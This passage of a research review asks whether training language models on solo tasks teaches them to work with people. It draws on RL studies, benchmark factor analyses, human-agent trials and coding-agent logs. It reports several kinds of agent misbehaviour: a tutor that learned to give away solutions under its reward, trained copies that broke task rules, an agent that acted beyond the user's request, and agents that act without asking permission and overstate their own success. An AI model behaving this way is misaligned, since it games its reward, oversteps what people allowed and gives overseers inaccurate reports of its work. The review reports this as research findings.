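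*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) reports a similar gain in a much larger model from NVIDIA. Training on single requests raised its MultiChallenge score from 58.3% to 66.6% (95% interval for the gain, 5.5 to 11.2 points). In one conversation, a user mentions having high blood pressure and wanting to lose weight, then later asks for a weekly plan for training with a partner who has asthma and wants to build muscle. The original model planned for the user's weight loss in none of eight attempts, and the trained model did so in five of eight.

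The two models improved in different areas, though. The small model improved most at retaining instructions, by 22.1 points, compared with 6.3 for the large one. The large model improved most at editing earlier versions of a text, by 14.4 points. The small model gained about 2 points there, if its overall score is a plain average of the benchmark's four parts. Improving a single skill of tracking requirements wouldn't obviously produce this pattern, although the two models may have started with different weaknesses.

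These results are good evidence that solo practice can improve one part of assistance, remembering what a person has said. They don't extend to asking questions, because Mehta and Chen ran MultiChallenge as a replay in which the user's turns are already written, so a good question can't bring out new information.

Mehta and Chen also trained separate copies of the same model on four other kinds of autonomous task. The copy trained on office tools learned something closer to noticing a gap in its instructions. One test was a finance task with instructions to send statements to clients with unpaid balances and to follow "our standard statement distribution policy", which was in an email. The original model never opened the inbox, assumed the usual practice and sent two statements, one of them for a balance too small to qualify. The trained copy read the email and sent only one statement.

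Across 600 such tasks, the share in which the model opened neither the inbox nor Slack fell from 74.3% to 41.2%. This result goes further than Surge AI's earlier experiments, in which the trained models got better at following requirements they could already see. Autonomous training taught this model to look for information that its instructions left out. But the information was always somewhere in the company's records, so the test doesn't show whether the model would ask a colleague for something that wasn't there.

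A copy trained only on questions about PDF documents also looked in more places, and its completion rate on these tasks rose by 8 points. But it broke at least one of the task's rules in 40.0% of cases, up from 34.7% before training. For the copy trained on office tools, that rate fell from 37.3% to 32.5%. Its training reward dropped to zero or below if it made a forbidden change, while the PDF training had no such penalty. So the ability to find information carried over to new tools more readily than the ability to stay within limits, and a person who delegates work to a model needs it to have both.

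### From teaching to solving

Evidence in the other direction comes from tutoring. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to help a simulated student with mathematics. A different language model played the student, and a conversation could last up to 16 turns. Afterwards, the student made several attempts at the problem. The tutor's reward was

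R = (share of the student's attempts that were correct) − λ · (1 if any judge rejected the conversation, otherwise 0).

Language models judged whether the tutor gave away the solution and whether it gave suitable help. The table shows how the penalty λ changed the result on 500 new problems.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
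| λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to tell the student the answer. Rewarding the joint result may teach other assistants to do the person's part for them too, because that may be the quickest way to improve the result. Whether that is a fault depends on what the person wants. It is a fault when the person is a student, but perhaps not when they are filling in a tax return. The study also can't show that the tutor taught anything lasting, because the simulated student could still see the conversation when it answered and was never tested on a new problem.

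Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues checked solo performance by running three standard benchmarks on a version trained with a stricter penalty. Its score fell from 77.9% to 77.3% on general knowledge, from 86.8% to 86.1% on school mathematics, and from 75.4% to 73.6% on harder mathematics. The harder mathematics test has 500 problems, so a change of 1.8 points is well within chance variation. A version that reasoned privately before each reply scored 76.8% on the same test.

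The training method mattered more. Training the model to imitate conversations that the judges had accepted lowered its score on the harder mathematics to 66.0%. A developer who tried only imitation might have concluded that learning to teach makes a model worse at solving problems.

They conclude that tutoring practice did not damage the model's ability to solve problems, but another of their tests makes this less certain. On the problem-solving part of a tutoring benchmark, the original model scored 87% and the version trained without a penalty scored 86%. The versions with penalties of 0.75 and 1.25 scored 79% and 83%. If the drop is real, it could come from habit rather than a loss of skill, because a model that has learned to withhold solutions may sometimes do so even when the user wants one. Repeating the test with a clear instruction to solve the problem would help distinguish the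 two explanations.

Sun and colleagues found much the same with software, where practice on vague reports slightly lowered success with full reports. So far, solo practice has often improved scores on interactive tests, while interactive practice has left solo scores about the same. One reason may be that nearly every interactive test includes a task to complete, so a model that gets better at the task scores higher. A tutor's reward, by contrast, depends on what the student manages to do, so the tutor benefits only indirectly from solving the problem more skilfully. However, few studies have trained models on interactive tasks and tested them on solo ones, and a larger or more varied set of interactive tasks might give a different result.

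### The deciding experiment

To decide between the three views, researchers could train two copies of one capable model on the same jobs in two forms. Software repairs would suit this, because King and Flanigan have already turned them into conversations. One copy would get full reports, and the other would get vague reports and a simulated user who has the details.

Both copies should have an action for messaging the user, even though the user has nothing to add to a full report. Otherwise, the copy trained alone might do badly later just because the action was unfamiliar. Both should receive the same reward, which is the result of the tests minus a small fixed penalty per message. The reward should not include a bonus for good questions, because that would directly train the behaviour the experiment is supposed to measure.

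Conversations change the length of a job, so giving both copies the same number of jobs would not give them the same amount of training. Researchers should instead give both copies the same total computation and save each one at several stages. They could then compare the copies both after equal training and at equal solo performance. They should also repeat each copy's training several times, since a difference between two single runs may be luck. Carroll et al. and Strouse et al. both trained their agents from five random starting points.

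After training, both copies would attempt new jobs in both forms. They would also attempt other kinds of work, such as office tasks, to test whether anything they had learned about users applies outside software. Finally, researchers would run the vague jobs again with instructions on when and how to ask.

The numbers below are invented to show what each view predicts for a model that starts at 50% with full reports and 30% with vague ones.

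| Success rate after training | General skill | Separate skills | Habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reports, copy trained alone | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Full reports, copy trained with users | 60% | 52% | 60% |
| Vague reports, copy trained alone | 40% | 33% | 33% |
| Vague reports, copy trained with users | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Vague reports, copy trained alone, with instructions on asking | 40% | 34% | 42% |

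Real results would probably fall between these columns, and researchers can use the last three rows to measure where. Suppose the copies score 33% and 42% on vague reports, and instructions raise the copy trained alone to 37.5%. The instructions have then closed half of the gap, so about half of it was habit. The other half came from something these instructions could not supply. Better instructions might close more of it, so researchers should write them carefully and try more than one set.

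The trial with people would be the expensive part. Developers could bring unsolved problems from their own software, so that they really would know things that the model does not, and work with each copy without knowing which is which. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two success rates near 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, each copy needs about

n = 2 · 0.25 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

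independent sessions. That is about 390 sessions per copy for a difference of 10 points and about 1,570 for a difference of 5. Having each person work with both copies, as Strouse and colleagues had their players do with every agent, would reduce these numbers. Even so, it would make sense to run the full set of comparisons with simulated users and use people only for the most important ones.

People also adapt, as they did in Overcooked. A developer who works for a week with a model that never asks questions may start writing fuller reports. The copy trained alone might then do as well as the copy trained with users, even if it lacked a skill, because the developer would be doing extra work to make up for it. The trial should therefore measure people's time and effort as well as success, and last long enough for these habits to form.

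None of the experiments above has this whole design. The Overcooked studies compared training partners and tested the results with real people, but in a game with a fixed goal and no language. DeepSeek compared two kinds of autonomous training, and Sun and colleagues did not train a copy on full reports. Among the language-model experiments, Mehta and Chen's comes closest. They trained five copies of one model with nearly the same recipe, each on a single kind of task. But none of the five kinds includes a user, and they tested most copies only in the area each had trained for. Training a sixth copy with simulated users, and testing all six both with and without a user, would supply most of what is missing apart from the trial with people.

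## Comparisons of released models working alone and with people

Until someone runs that experiment, researchers can compare released models, which is cheaper. Developers have trained these models on different mixtures of tasks, and many benchmarks already rank them. If helping people and working autonomously depend on the same general skill, the models that do best alone should also do best with people.

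### One dimension in benchmark scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Principal component analysis measures how strong this pattern is. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. With one coding and one maths benchmark, for example, the first component might be the sum of the two scores and the second their difference, which shows whether a model is relatively better at coding.

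If k benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, the largest component holds a share of

(1 + (k − 1) · r) / k

of the total variance. With two benchmarks, that is 50% when they are unrelated and 85% when r is 0.7.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the data behind Epoch's capabilities index, which combines 39 benchmarks. The largest component explains about half the variance. Its weights are all positive, even for benchmarks as different as graduate-level science questions and software repair, so it looks like a measure of general capability.

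Only one other component was distinguishable from what random data would produce, and it was borderline. It gives positive weight to agentic tasks, such as simulated office work and operating a computer, and negative weight to visual tasks and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

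Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats the smaller component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics.

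The imbalance between Claude's software and mathematics performance may be shrinking. In Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude models still do better on software than their general scores predict, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within a point of the prediction for mathematics. Anthropic may have trained them on more mathematics, or a general ability may have caught up. Controlled training experiments, unlike leaderboards, can distinguish these explanations.

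Epoch AI later compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The small difference suggests that a general ability contributes to scores across categories, but some pairs had only five models in common. Release dates also inflate the correlations, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any benchmark.

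Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, estimated the effect of release dates using a leaderboard with scores for 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) on all 12 of its benchmarks. A general factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the variation in that factor. Adjusting for date lowered the factor's share to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range for this drop includes zero.

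Zhu also tested whether four benchmarks of paid or agentic work measure something distinct. They did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu set in advance. But three factors predicted a model's score on a withheld benchmark of this kind slightly better than its average score on the other benchmarks did, explaining 80.8% of the variance instead of 77.1%. This advantage appeared with linear prediction methods but reversed with tree-based ones, which fitted worse. A single index therefore captures most of the differences between models but may miss some further structure.

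The general factor's share also depends on the choice of benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five. Yet the second paper also found a correlation of only 0.04 between a code-writing test and a hard test of general knowledge.

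### Benchmarks rarely include a person

These analyses can only detect dimensions that at least one benchmark measures. None of the benchmarks with large weights in Epoch AI's components includes a real person, although The Agent Company, which simulates an office, has colleagues played by language models. For the correlations, Epoch AI grouped benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and "other".

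Indices with several axes have the same gap. Fitting four axes to this kind of data produces one each for abstract puzzles, science, agentic work and older question-answering tests.

Zhu's data come closer, because τ²-bench and a related banking benchmark use simulated customers. When Zhu extracted three factors, both benchmarks fell on the same factor as the autonomous work benchmarks, which fits the general-skill view. But of the four benchmarks on that factor, τ²-bench had the weakest link to it, and it also stood apart from the other benchmarks in a cluster analysis. Two benchmarks are too few to establish or rule out a factor for working with simulated users, let alone real people.

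### Five agents and 93 workers

In *CollabSkill*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents with 93 US workers, recruited through the freelancing site Upwork, who averaged 9.6 years' experience in their occupations. Each worker received tasks from their own field, with a randomly assigned agent for each task. One task was to turn the arrangements for a four-day trip to a wedding in Istanbul into a spreadsheet with a tab for each day. The workers completed 386 sessions, and AI graders scored the finished files from 0 to 100.

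Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI run in a text terminal. The other two agents are Claude Cowork, a desktop application that uses the same model as Claude Code, and Manus, which runs in a browser.

A plain average would favour an agent that happened to get better workers. Shao and colleagues therefore modelled each score as

y = s_A + s_H + ε,

where s_A is the agent's skill, s_H is the worker's skill and ε is random variation. Suppose Ana scores 80 with agent X and 74 with agent Y, while Ben scores 68 with Y and 62 with Z. On plain averages, X leads Z by 18 points. But Ana did 6 points better than Ben with the same agent, so the model attributes 6 of the 18 points to her and 12 to the agents. Workers who use several agents connect the whole comparison in this way.

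Shao and colleagues then ran the three terminal agents alone, using a prompt written by AI researchers, on the 165 tasks that workers had attempted. The table compares these results with the skill ratings and public benchmarks.

| Agent | Rating with people | Alone on the same tasks | SWE-bench Verified | GDPval (office work) | SciCode (scientific code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 74.8 | 77.2 | 71.4 | 42.5 | 46.8 |
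| Codex | 71.3 | 78.0 | 72.8 | 49.7 | 54.6 |
| Gemini CLI | 69.6 | 79.4 | 69.6 | 40.3 | 56.1 |

On the same tasks, the agents' ranking when working with people is the reverse of their ranking when working alone. Working alone, Codex also outperforms Claude Code on the three public benchmarks, but Gemini CLI does so on only one of them.

The tasks came with full instructions and reference files, so the workers seldom had facts the agent needed, but they could contribute judgement, corrections and checking. A reversal here would therefore reflect how well an agent works with someone who guides and reviews it more than whether it notices missing information.

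### How firm the reversal is

The rating model gives a probability above 99.9% that Claude Code is better than Codex when working with people. This figure depends on a standard error of only about 0.16 points for each agent's rating, which is much too small. With some 77 sessions per agent, the error would be that small only if session scores varied randomly by less than about 1.5 points. The correlations that Shao and colleagues report imply that the scores had a standard deviation of about 23 points.

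With that much variation, the standard error is about 2.6 points for a plain average over 77 sessions and about 3.7 points for the difference between two agents. The gap between Claude Code and Codex is 3.5 points, slightly less than that error. Accounting for differences between workers would reduce the error somewhat, but not to less than a point.

The comparison between Gemini CLI and Claude Code is better evidence of a reversal. Gemini CLI scored 2.3 points higher when the agents worked alone but 5.2 points lower when they worked with people, a swing of 7.5 points. If solo scores vary about as much as session scores, the standard error of this swing is 4 or 5 points, so the result is suggestive but could still be due to chance.

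Shao and colleagues also recomputed the ranking 10,000 times from random resamples of the sessions, which shows its uncertainty more realistically than the rating model's own error estimates. Claude Cowork came first in 71% of the resamples and Claude Code in 23%. The average agreement between rankings implies that about 18% of the pairs of agents changed order. Claude Code's average rank was 2.1, compared with 3.6 for Codex and 4.3 for Gemini CLI, so its lead over them is probably real but far from certain. The top two agents never changed places when the researchers removed one worker at a time, but removing one of 93 workers could hardly change much.

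The graders were Gemini CLI and Claude Code. Models tend to favour their own work, so Codex could be at a disadvantage because it had no grader from its own family. But if the same graders scored the solo work, a constant bias would affect both rankings and could not reverse them. The graders' accuracy is a larger concern. On 135 pieces of work, the automatic scores correlated at 0.66 with scores based on expert-written rubrics, or 0.72 without three outliers.

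The effort settings were also unequal. Codex ran at medium effort, Gemini CLI chose its own model setting, and Manus ran in a "lite" version. Keeping the same settings for the solo runs makes the two rankings comparable, but effort can matter differently when a person is waiting for each reply. The result therefore applies to these configurations and might have been different with each developer's best model.

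### The effect of the interface and the worker

Claude Cowork scored 76.7 when working with people, 2 points above Claude Code. Both use the same model, so any real difference between them must come from the software around it. Workers told Cowork how to behave, for instance to be concise or to ask questions first, in 60% of sessions, compared with 39–49% for the other agents. A graphical window may suit office workers better than a terminal.

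The gap between the two Claude products is more than half as large as the gap between Claude Code and Codex. Shao and colleagues attribute the differences among the terminal agents mainly to their models, because the interfaces are similar. But the agents also differ in their standing instructions and in how they display their work, and either difference could affect how well a worker can guide them.

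Workers appeared to matter even more than interfaces. The quarter of workers with the highest estimated skill produced better results than the agent alone 74% of the time, while the lowest quarter did so 27% of the time. However, Shao and colleagues estimated skill from the same sessions they used to measure these win rates, with only about four sessions per worker. If every worker were equally skilled and the teams were, on average, as good as the agent alone, sorting workers by scores that differed only by luck would still give the top quarter a win rate of roughly two-thirds and the bottom quarter roughly one-third. The real differences are therefore probably much smaller than the reported ones. Estimating each worker's skill from some sessions and measuring the win rate in others would avoid this problem.

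Some of the difference seems to be real. Workers who were more familiar with language models before the study had higher estimated skill, with a correlation of about 0.3. Sessions in which the worker said who the output was for scored 16.5 points higher on average, while the number of messages was not significantly associated with the score. These are only correlations, and the workers who mentioned the audience may also have been better at the job.

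### What could cause a reversal

If a larger trial confirmed the reversal, it would show that a model's ability to work well alone is at least partly separable from its ability to work well with people. Researchers could not conclude from this that training environments caused the difference, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not disclose which tasks they trained these models on, and the models differ in many other ways.

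The reversal could also come from the agents' habits. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) describes how agents act, separately from how well they score. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in both Claude products that Shao and colleagues tested, was one of the three models that planned most, while nearly every OpenAI model planned less than average. An agent that plans more may be easier for a worker to follow and correct, but nobody has tested that link. Shao and colleagues did not give any of the agents extra instructions for working with people, so their results can't show whether the reversal came from habit or skill.

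### Solo and collaborative ability in people

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found a similar separation between people's ability to work alone and their ability to work with AI. They analysed 667 people's answers to reasoning questions, with and without help from a model. They used item response theory, which estimates the chance of a correct answer from the question's difficulty and the person's ability. They gave each person one ability for working alone and another for working with AI.

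In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), two abilities predicted the answers better than one, improving a standard measure of predictive accuracy by 50.9, about five times the standard error of that improvement. People who were better at inferring what others know and adapting to it did better with AI, but no better alone. The estimated benefit of AI for someone with none of this ability was close to zero, but the interval is too wide to conclude that such a person would gain nothing.

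The study separated solo from collaborative ability in users, but it can't show that models have the same two abilities. That would require testing many models, each with many people, and the study had only two models. GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. The stronger model helped more, as the general-skill view predicts, but Riedl and Weidmann found that its lead was smaller when people used the models than when the models worked alone.

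*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) similarly found that a model's accuracy by itself did not predict how accurate a person would be when using it. The study drew on 7,336 conversations between people and two models.

Riedl and Weidmann also found that weaker solvers gained the most from AI. This is a problem for additive ratings like those of Shao and colleagues, which assume that replacing one agent with another changes every worker's score by the same amount. If one agent mostly helps beginners and another mostly helps experts, their ranking depends on who takes part.

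Solo performance matters more in larger reviews. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pools 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis updated automatically as new studies appear, reports that the best predictor of whether AI helped people was whether the AI or the person did better alone on that task. People also benefited more when they and the AI divided the work.

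So a model that is bad at a task is usually a poor partner for it, which is consistent with the separate-skills view. But the reviews compare AI with people on each task, rather than comparing equally capable models that differ in how well they collaborate.

### More effort from the user

A single score for a team also doesn't show how much work the person had to do. Shen, Chen and colleagues introduced a way to measure this, called collaborative effort scaling, in *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* (2025), later published as *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents* (2026). The method plots the quality of the work against the user's effort. A good collaborator's curve keeps rising for as long as the user keeps contributing.

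Three numbers summarise the curve. Overall utility is the best quality reached in any round, averaged over tasks. Refinement gain is the improvement from the first full draft to that best version. Usability drop is the quality lost if the user gives up after a set number of rounds without progress.

The task was travel planning. A simulated user, played by GPT-4o, knew the traveller's preferences and worked with the agent for up to 30 rounds. One version of each agent could message the user, while the other also had an extra step in which it considered whether to consult the user before acting. The table shows each agent's score when working alone and its overall utility when working with the user, on a scale from 0 to 1.

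| Model | Alone | With user | With user and extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 0.617 | 0.680 | 0.681 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.572 | 0.450 | 0.687 |
| GPT-4o | 0.518 | 0.507 | 0.544 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.482 | 0.534 | 0.539 |

Quality stopped improving after about five rounds, even if the user continued. Taking the best of many rounds also inflates the collaborative versions' scores. GPT-4o's final collaborative plans scored 0.479 and 0.492, below the 0.518 it scored alone. Shen and colleagues found that agents working with the user were more likely to get stuck repeating actions.

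Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked second when working alone but last with the user when the extra step was left out. With the step, it came first by a small margin, and the other three models kept their solo order. In this test, changing the harness removed most of the apparent lack of collaborative skill, as the habits view predicts. The extra step had a drawback with impatient users, however. If the user gave up when progress stalled, Claude 4.0 Sonnet lost 35% of its final quality with the step and 21% without it.

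### The same tasks with and without a scripted user

In *RealCLI*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a larger paired comparison with newer models, running 11 models in three harnesses on 101 command-line tasks. Each task had an autonomous version and an interactive one, in which a scripted user supplied parts of the specification in stages, corrected earlier requests and decided whether to authorise risky actions. The same program checked the final result in both versions.

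In the Claude Code harness, the models passed 47.4% of tasks alone and 46.8% with the user. Their ranking also barely changed. Across the 11 models, the published pass rates alone and with the user have a correlation of about 0.88, compared with about 0.80 in another harness, Terminus-2. This is close to what the general-skill view predicts. But the scripted user sometimes volunteers missing details, so a model can succeed without noticing it needs them.

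Individual results changed more than the averages. Adding the user turned 17.9% of runs from failure to success and 18.5% from success to failure. Liu and colleagues infer that success depends on how a model handles the user's messages, but chance could produce changes of this size. If a model solves a task half the time, 25% of pairs of identical runs will show a success followed by a failure, and another 25% will show the reverse. Comparing repeated autonomous runs would show how much of the change comes from the user.

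They also scored how the models treated the user, including whether a model would stop before packaging sensitive files at the user's casual request. These collaboration scores correlated less strongly with solo success, at about 0.65 in Claude Code and 0.41 in Terminus-2. Of the interactive runs that completed the task, 91% failed at least one collaboration check.

The coarse scoring weakens this apparent evidence for separate skills. A model gets credit for a type of situation only if it handles at least 75% of the cases perfectly, so one more mistake can change a pass to a fail.

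The harness could also change a model's collaboration score. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 53.5 in Claude Code and 14.6 in Terminus-2, while its pass rate with the user changed only from 57.4% to 54.5%. Its weights were the same in both, so it evidently could collaborate much better than it did in Terminus-2. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 14.7 and 19.1 in all three harnesses. It may lack some of the skills needed to collaborate, or it may have a stronger habit of continuing without the user.

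The models handled 98.8% of cases where the user simply made one change after another, but kept to earlier constraints in only 54.4% of relevant cases and dealt properly with conflicting instructions in 29.3%. Practice with users may not be the only way to improve these weaker areas, since Surge AI's small model became much better at following instructions from earlier in a conversation after training only on long single requests.

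## Evidence from coding agents in use and from tests of when they ask

In a benchmark, the designer decides how much information each request leaves out. Records of real work show what people ask agents to do, how often the agents check with them, and how often people step in. But these records can't show whether an agent that rarely asks lacks the skill to involve people or just isn't in the habit of doing so. Tests that change the agent's instructions or setting are better at distinguishing these two cases.

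### Coding sessions from open-source projects

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from developers who use a tool that records their work with coding agents and publishes it alongside their code. The collection was first released in April 2026, and by September it had almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 prompts from 589 users. About 69% of the sessions used Anthropic's Claude Code.

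Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, where a turn is one user message and everything the agent does in response. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns. They pushed back after about 46% of turns by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. These rates stayed fairly stable from January to September. Agents asked more often when the user wanted code written (6.8% of turns) than when the user wanted code explained or tested (2.7%).

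The 46% figure is rough because a small language model labelled the prompts, and it agreed with people about whether a prompt was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases. Pushback also doesn't always mean the agent should have asked a question. In one session, a user asked for a README file to be updated, but the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word, so the original request had not been missing anything.

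Still, many developers want agents to ask more questions than they do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65% said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction. Overall, 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions are ambiguous. This preference was more common among developers who reported misunderstandings (66%) than among the others (40%).

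Baumann and colleagues also compared sessions by who wrote the code that the developer "committed", or saved to the project. They call a session "vibe coding" when the agent wrote at least 99% of that code.

| | Person wrote all the code | Both wrote code | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | 25.0% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| Median cost of the agent per 100 committed lines | $1.33 | $0.92 | $2.71 |
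| Median session time per 100 committed lines | 7.6 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes |
| Security flaws introduced per 1,000 lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The threefold cost difference overstates how much cheaper collaboration is than vibe coding, because the measure divides the agent's cost by all committed lines, including those the person typed. If the agent wrote half the lines in a typical collaborative session, it would cost about $1.84 per 100 lines it wrote. The figures also leave out the time people spent coding outside the session, and a developer's time usually costs far more than a dollar or two of computing. The security gap is stronger evidence, although people may choose vibe coding for projects where they care less about security.

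The table also says little about the value of asking, because Claude Code asked about equally often in all three kinds of session.

### Why Anthropic reports more questions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Claude also asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

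The two studies differ less about interruptions than about how often Claude asks questions. Anthropic found that new users interrupted in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, which is somewhat above the rate in *SWE-chat*. Different definitions probably explain much of the disagreement about questions. Baumann and colleagues illustrate a clarification with a call to AskUserQuestion, a tool that gives the user a set of options. If they counted only these calls, they missed questions that Claude typed at the end of an ordinary reply.

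Anthropic used a broader definition. It had Claude classify the reasons for stopping, and the most common was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering test results or other diagnostic information (21%). Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. If Claude stopped in 10% of turns, for example, it would be clarifying such a request in 1.3% of turns, so these questions may be rare under either definition.

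The samples also differ. Anthropic's data run from late 2025 to early 2026 and cover its users in general, while *SWE-chat* covers early adopters who publish their sessions. About 16% of the *SWE-chat* sessions come from a single project, the tool used to record the sessions.

The increase in questions on complex tasks suggests that Claude can sometimes recognise when it is uncertain. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask at the wrong moments, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before changing anything, may affect the figures. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, so a low rate of asking in Claude Code does not show the effect of training without users alone.

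### Noticing, asking and using the answer

Logs don't show how many requests lacked important information, so researchers have to remove the information themselves. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) removes it from the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It separates three steps: detecting that a task is underspecified, asking a targeted question, and using the answer.

The models had serious gaps in handling missing information. When they interacted with the user, however, they obtained vital details and performed up to 74% better than without interaction. This best-case figure is a relative improvement. For example, a rise from 20% of tasks solved to about 35% would be an improvement of that size.

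So models can benefit a lot from asking, even if they don't reliably recognise when they need to. Choosing a useful question may be another skill. The training in *Asking What Matters* used measurements of which kinds of missing information most affect success, instead of treating every gap as equally important.

### Judging an action and carrying it out

An agent can know everything it needs for a task and still lack permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios where the model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In one, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. The agent could reasonably move a thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days. Deleting it permanently is riskier, although the user's request is the same.

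In the main test, the models judged a proposed action. In a later test, they received 48 of the same scenarios as tasks to carry out, with simulated tools and the option to ask the user. Every model asked less often when it had to do the task. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but asked in only 4.2% of tasks. Gemini 3.6 Flash went from 40.0% to 6.7%.

Some of this drop could be reasonable, because the tasks didn't show the proposed action and a model could choose a safer one that needed no permission. But safer choices probably explain only part of the drop. The models still used the proposed tool in 60–84% of tasks, and two human reviewers estimated that about 95% of these calls carried out the intended action.

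The judgement test also listed asking for permission among the possible answers, while the tasks never mentioned permission. A model that can judge when to ask but doesn't usually do so might need that reminder. Pochampally changed several things at once, though, so the results don't show which change caused the drop.

The models' judgements varied in quality as well as caution. GPT-5.6 Sol chose to act in 80.6% of cases where most of the three human annotators would act and in 54.8% of cases where most would not, a separation of about 0.74 on the d′ scale used above for clarifying questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite acted in 71.0% and 20.2% of these cases, respectively, a separation of about 1.39. Flash-Lite matched the annotators' judgements best, yet it almost never asked when it had tools, as one would expect if habit were the problem.

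However, matching the annotators doesn't require much understanding. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looks for risky words and phrases about missing information, and it matched the annotators' answers more often than eight of the ten models did. In each of the 12 pairs of scenarios that differed mainly in what was at stake, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite acted equally often in both scenarios. It may have been responding to risky wording more than to the risk itself. The annotators also agreed with one another only moderately, so some of the "errors" are matters of opinion.

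Pochampally gave each model the same decisions in five equivalent formats, such as a menu or an open-ended question. The share of cases in which a model chose to act varied across formats by 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, but by 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. A score from one format is therefore a poor measure of how readily a model asks.

### Predicting 73% success and achieving 35%

Deciding when to involve a person also depends on how well a model can predict its own success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. A separate agent built on the same model then reviewed each patch and estimated the probability that it was correct. In a second version of the review, the researchers told the agent to look for bugs before estimating.

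| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | Discrimination, ordinary review | Discrimination, bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Discrimination here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5.

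Overconfidence can make an agent skip help that it needs. Suppose a person's help would guarantee success but halve the value of the job. An agent that succeeds 35% of the time should ask for help, because it would get 50% of the value by asking and an average of 35% by working alone. If it estimates its chance of success at 73%, it will work alone.

A developer could correct the average by lowering every estimate, but the estimates would still be a poor guide to which patches needed attention. Estimates made before starting work were slightly better at separating successes from failures (0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5), even though they used less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that this is because a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. Estimates made partway through a job usually fell as the work went on, but they fell about as much on jobs that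 succeeded as on jobs that failed.

The instruction to look for bugs made all three models more cautious. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points on correct patches and 12 points on incorrect ones, so it became no better at telling them apart. Gemini 3 Pro lowered its estimates by 5 and 18 points, and Claude Opus 4.5 by 8 and 16. These two models may have become better at recognising failure, but with only 100 jobs the differences could be due to chance.

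This is only indirect evidence about asking users questions. The tasks weren't deliberately vague, so a low estimate of success would often be a reason to test the patch rather than consult someone. The reviewing agents also couldn't run the code, and newer models may predict their success better. Still, the results show how an instruction can correct habitual overconfidence without closing a gap in skill.

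### What instructions and harnesses restore

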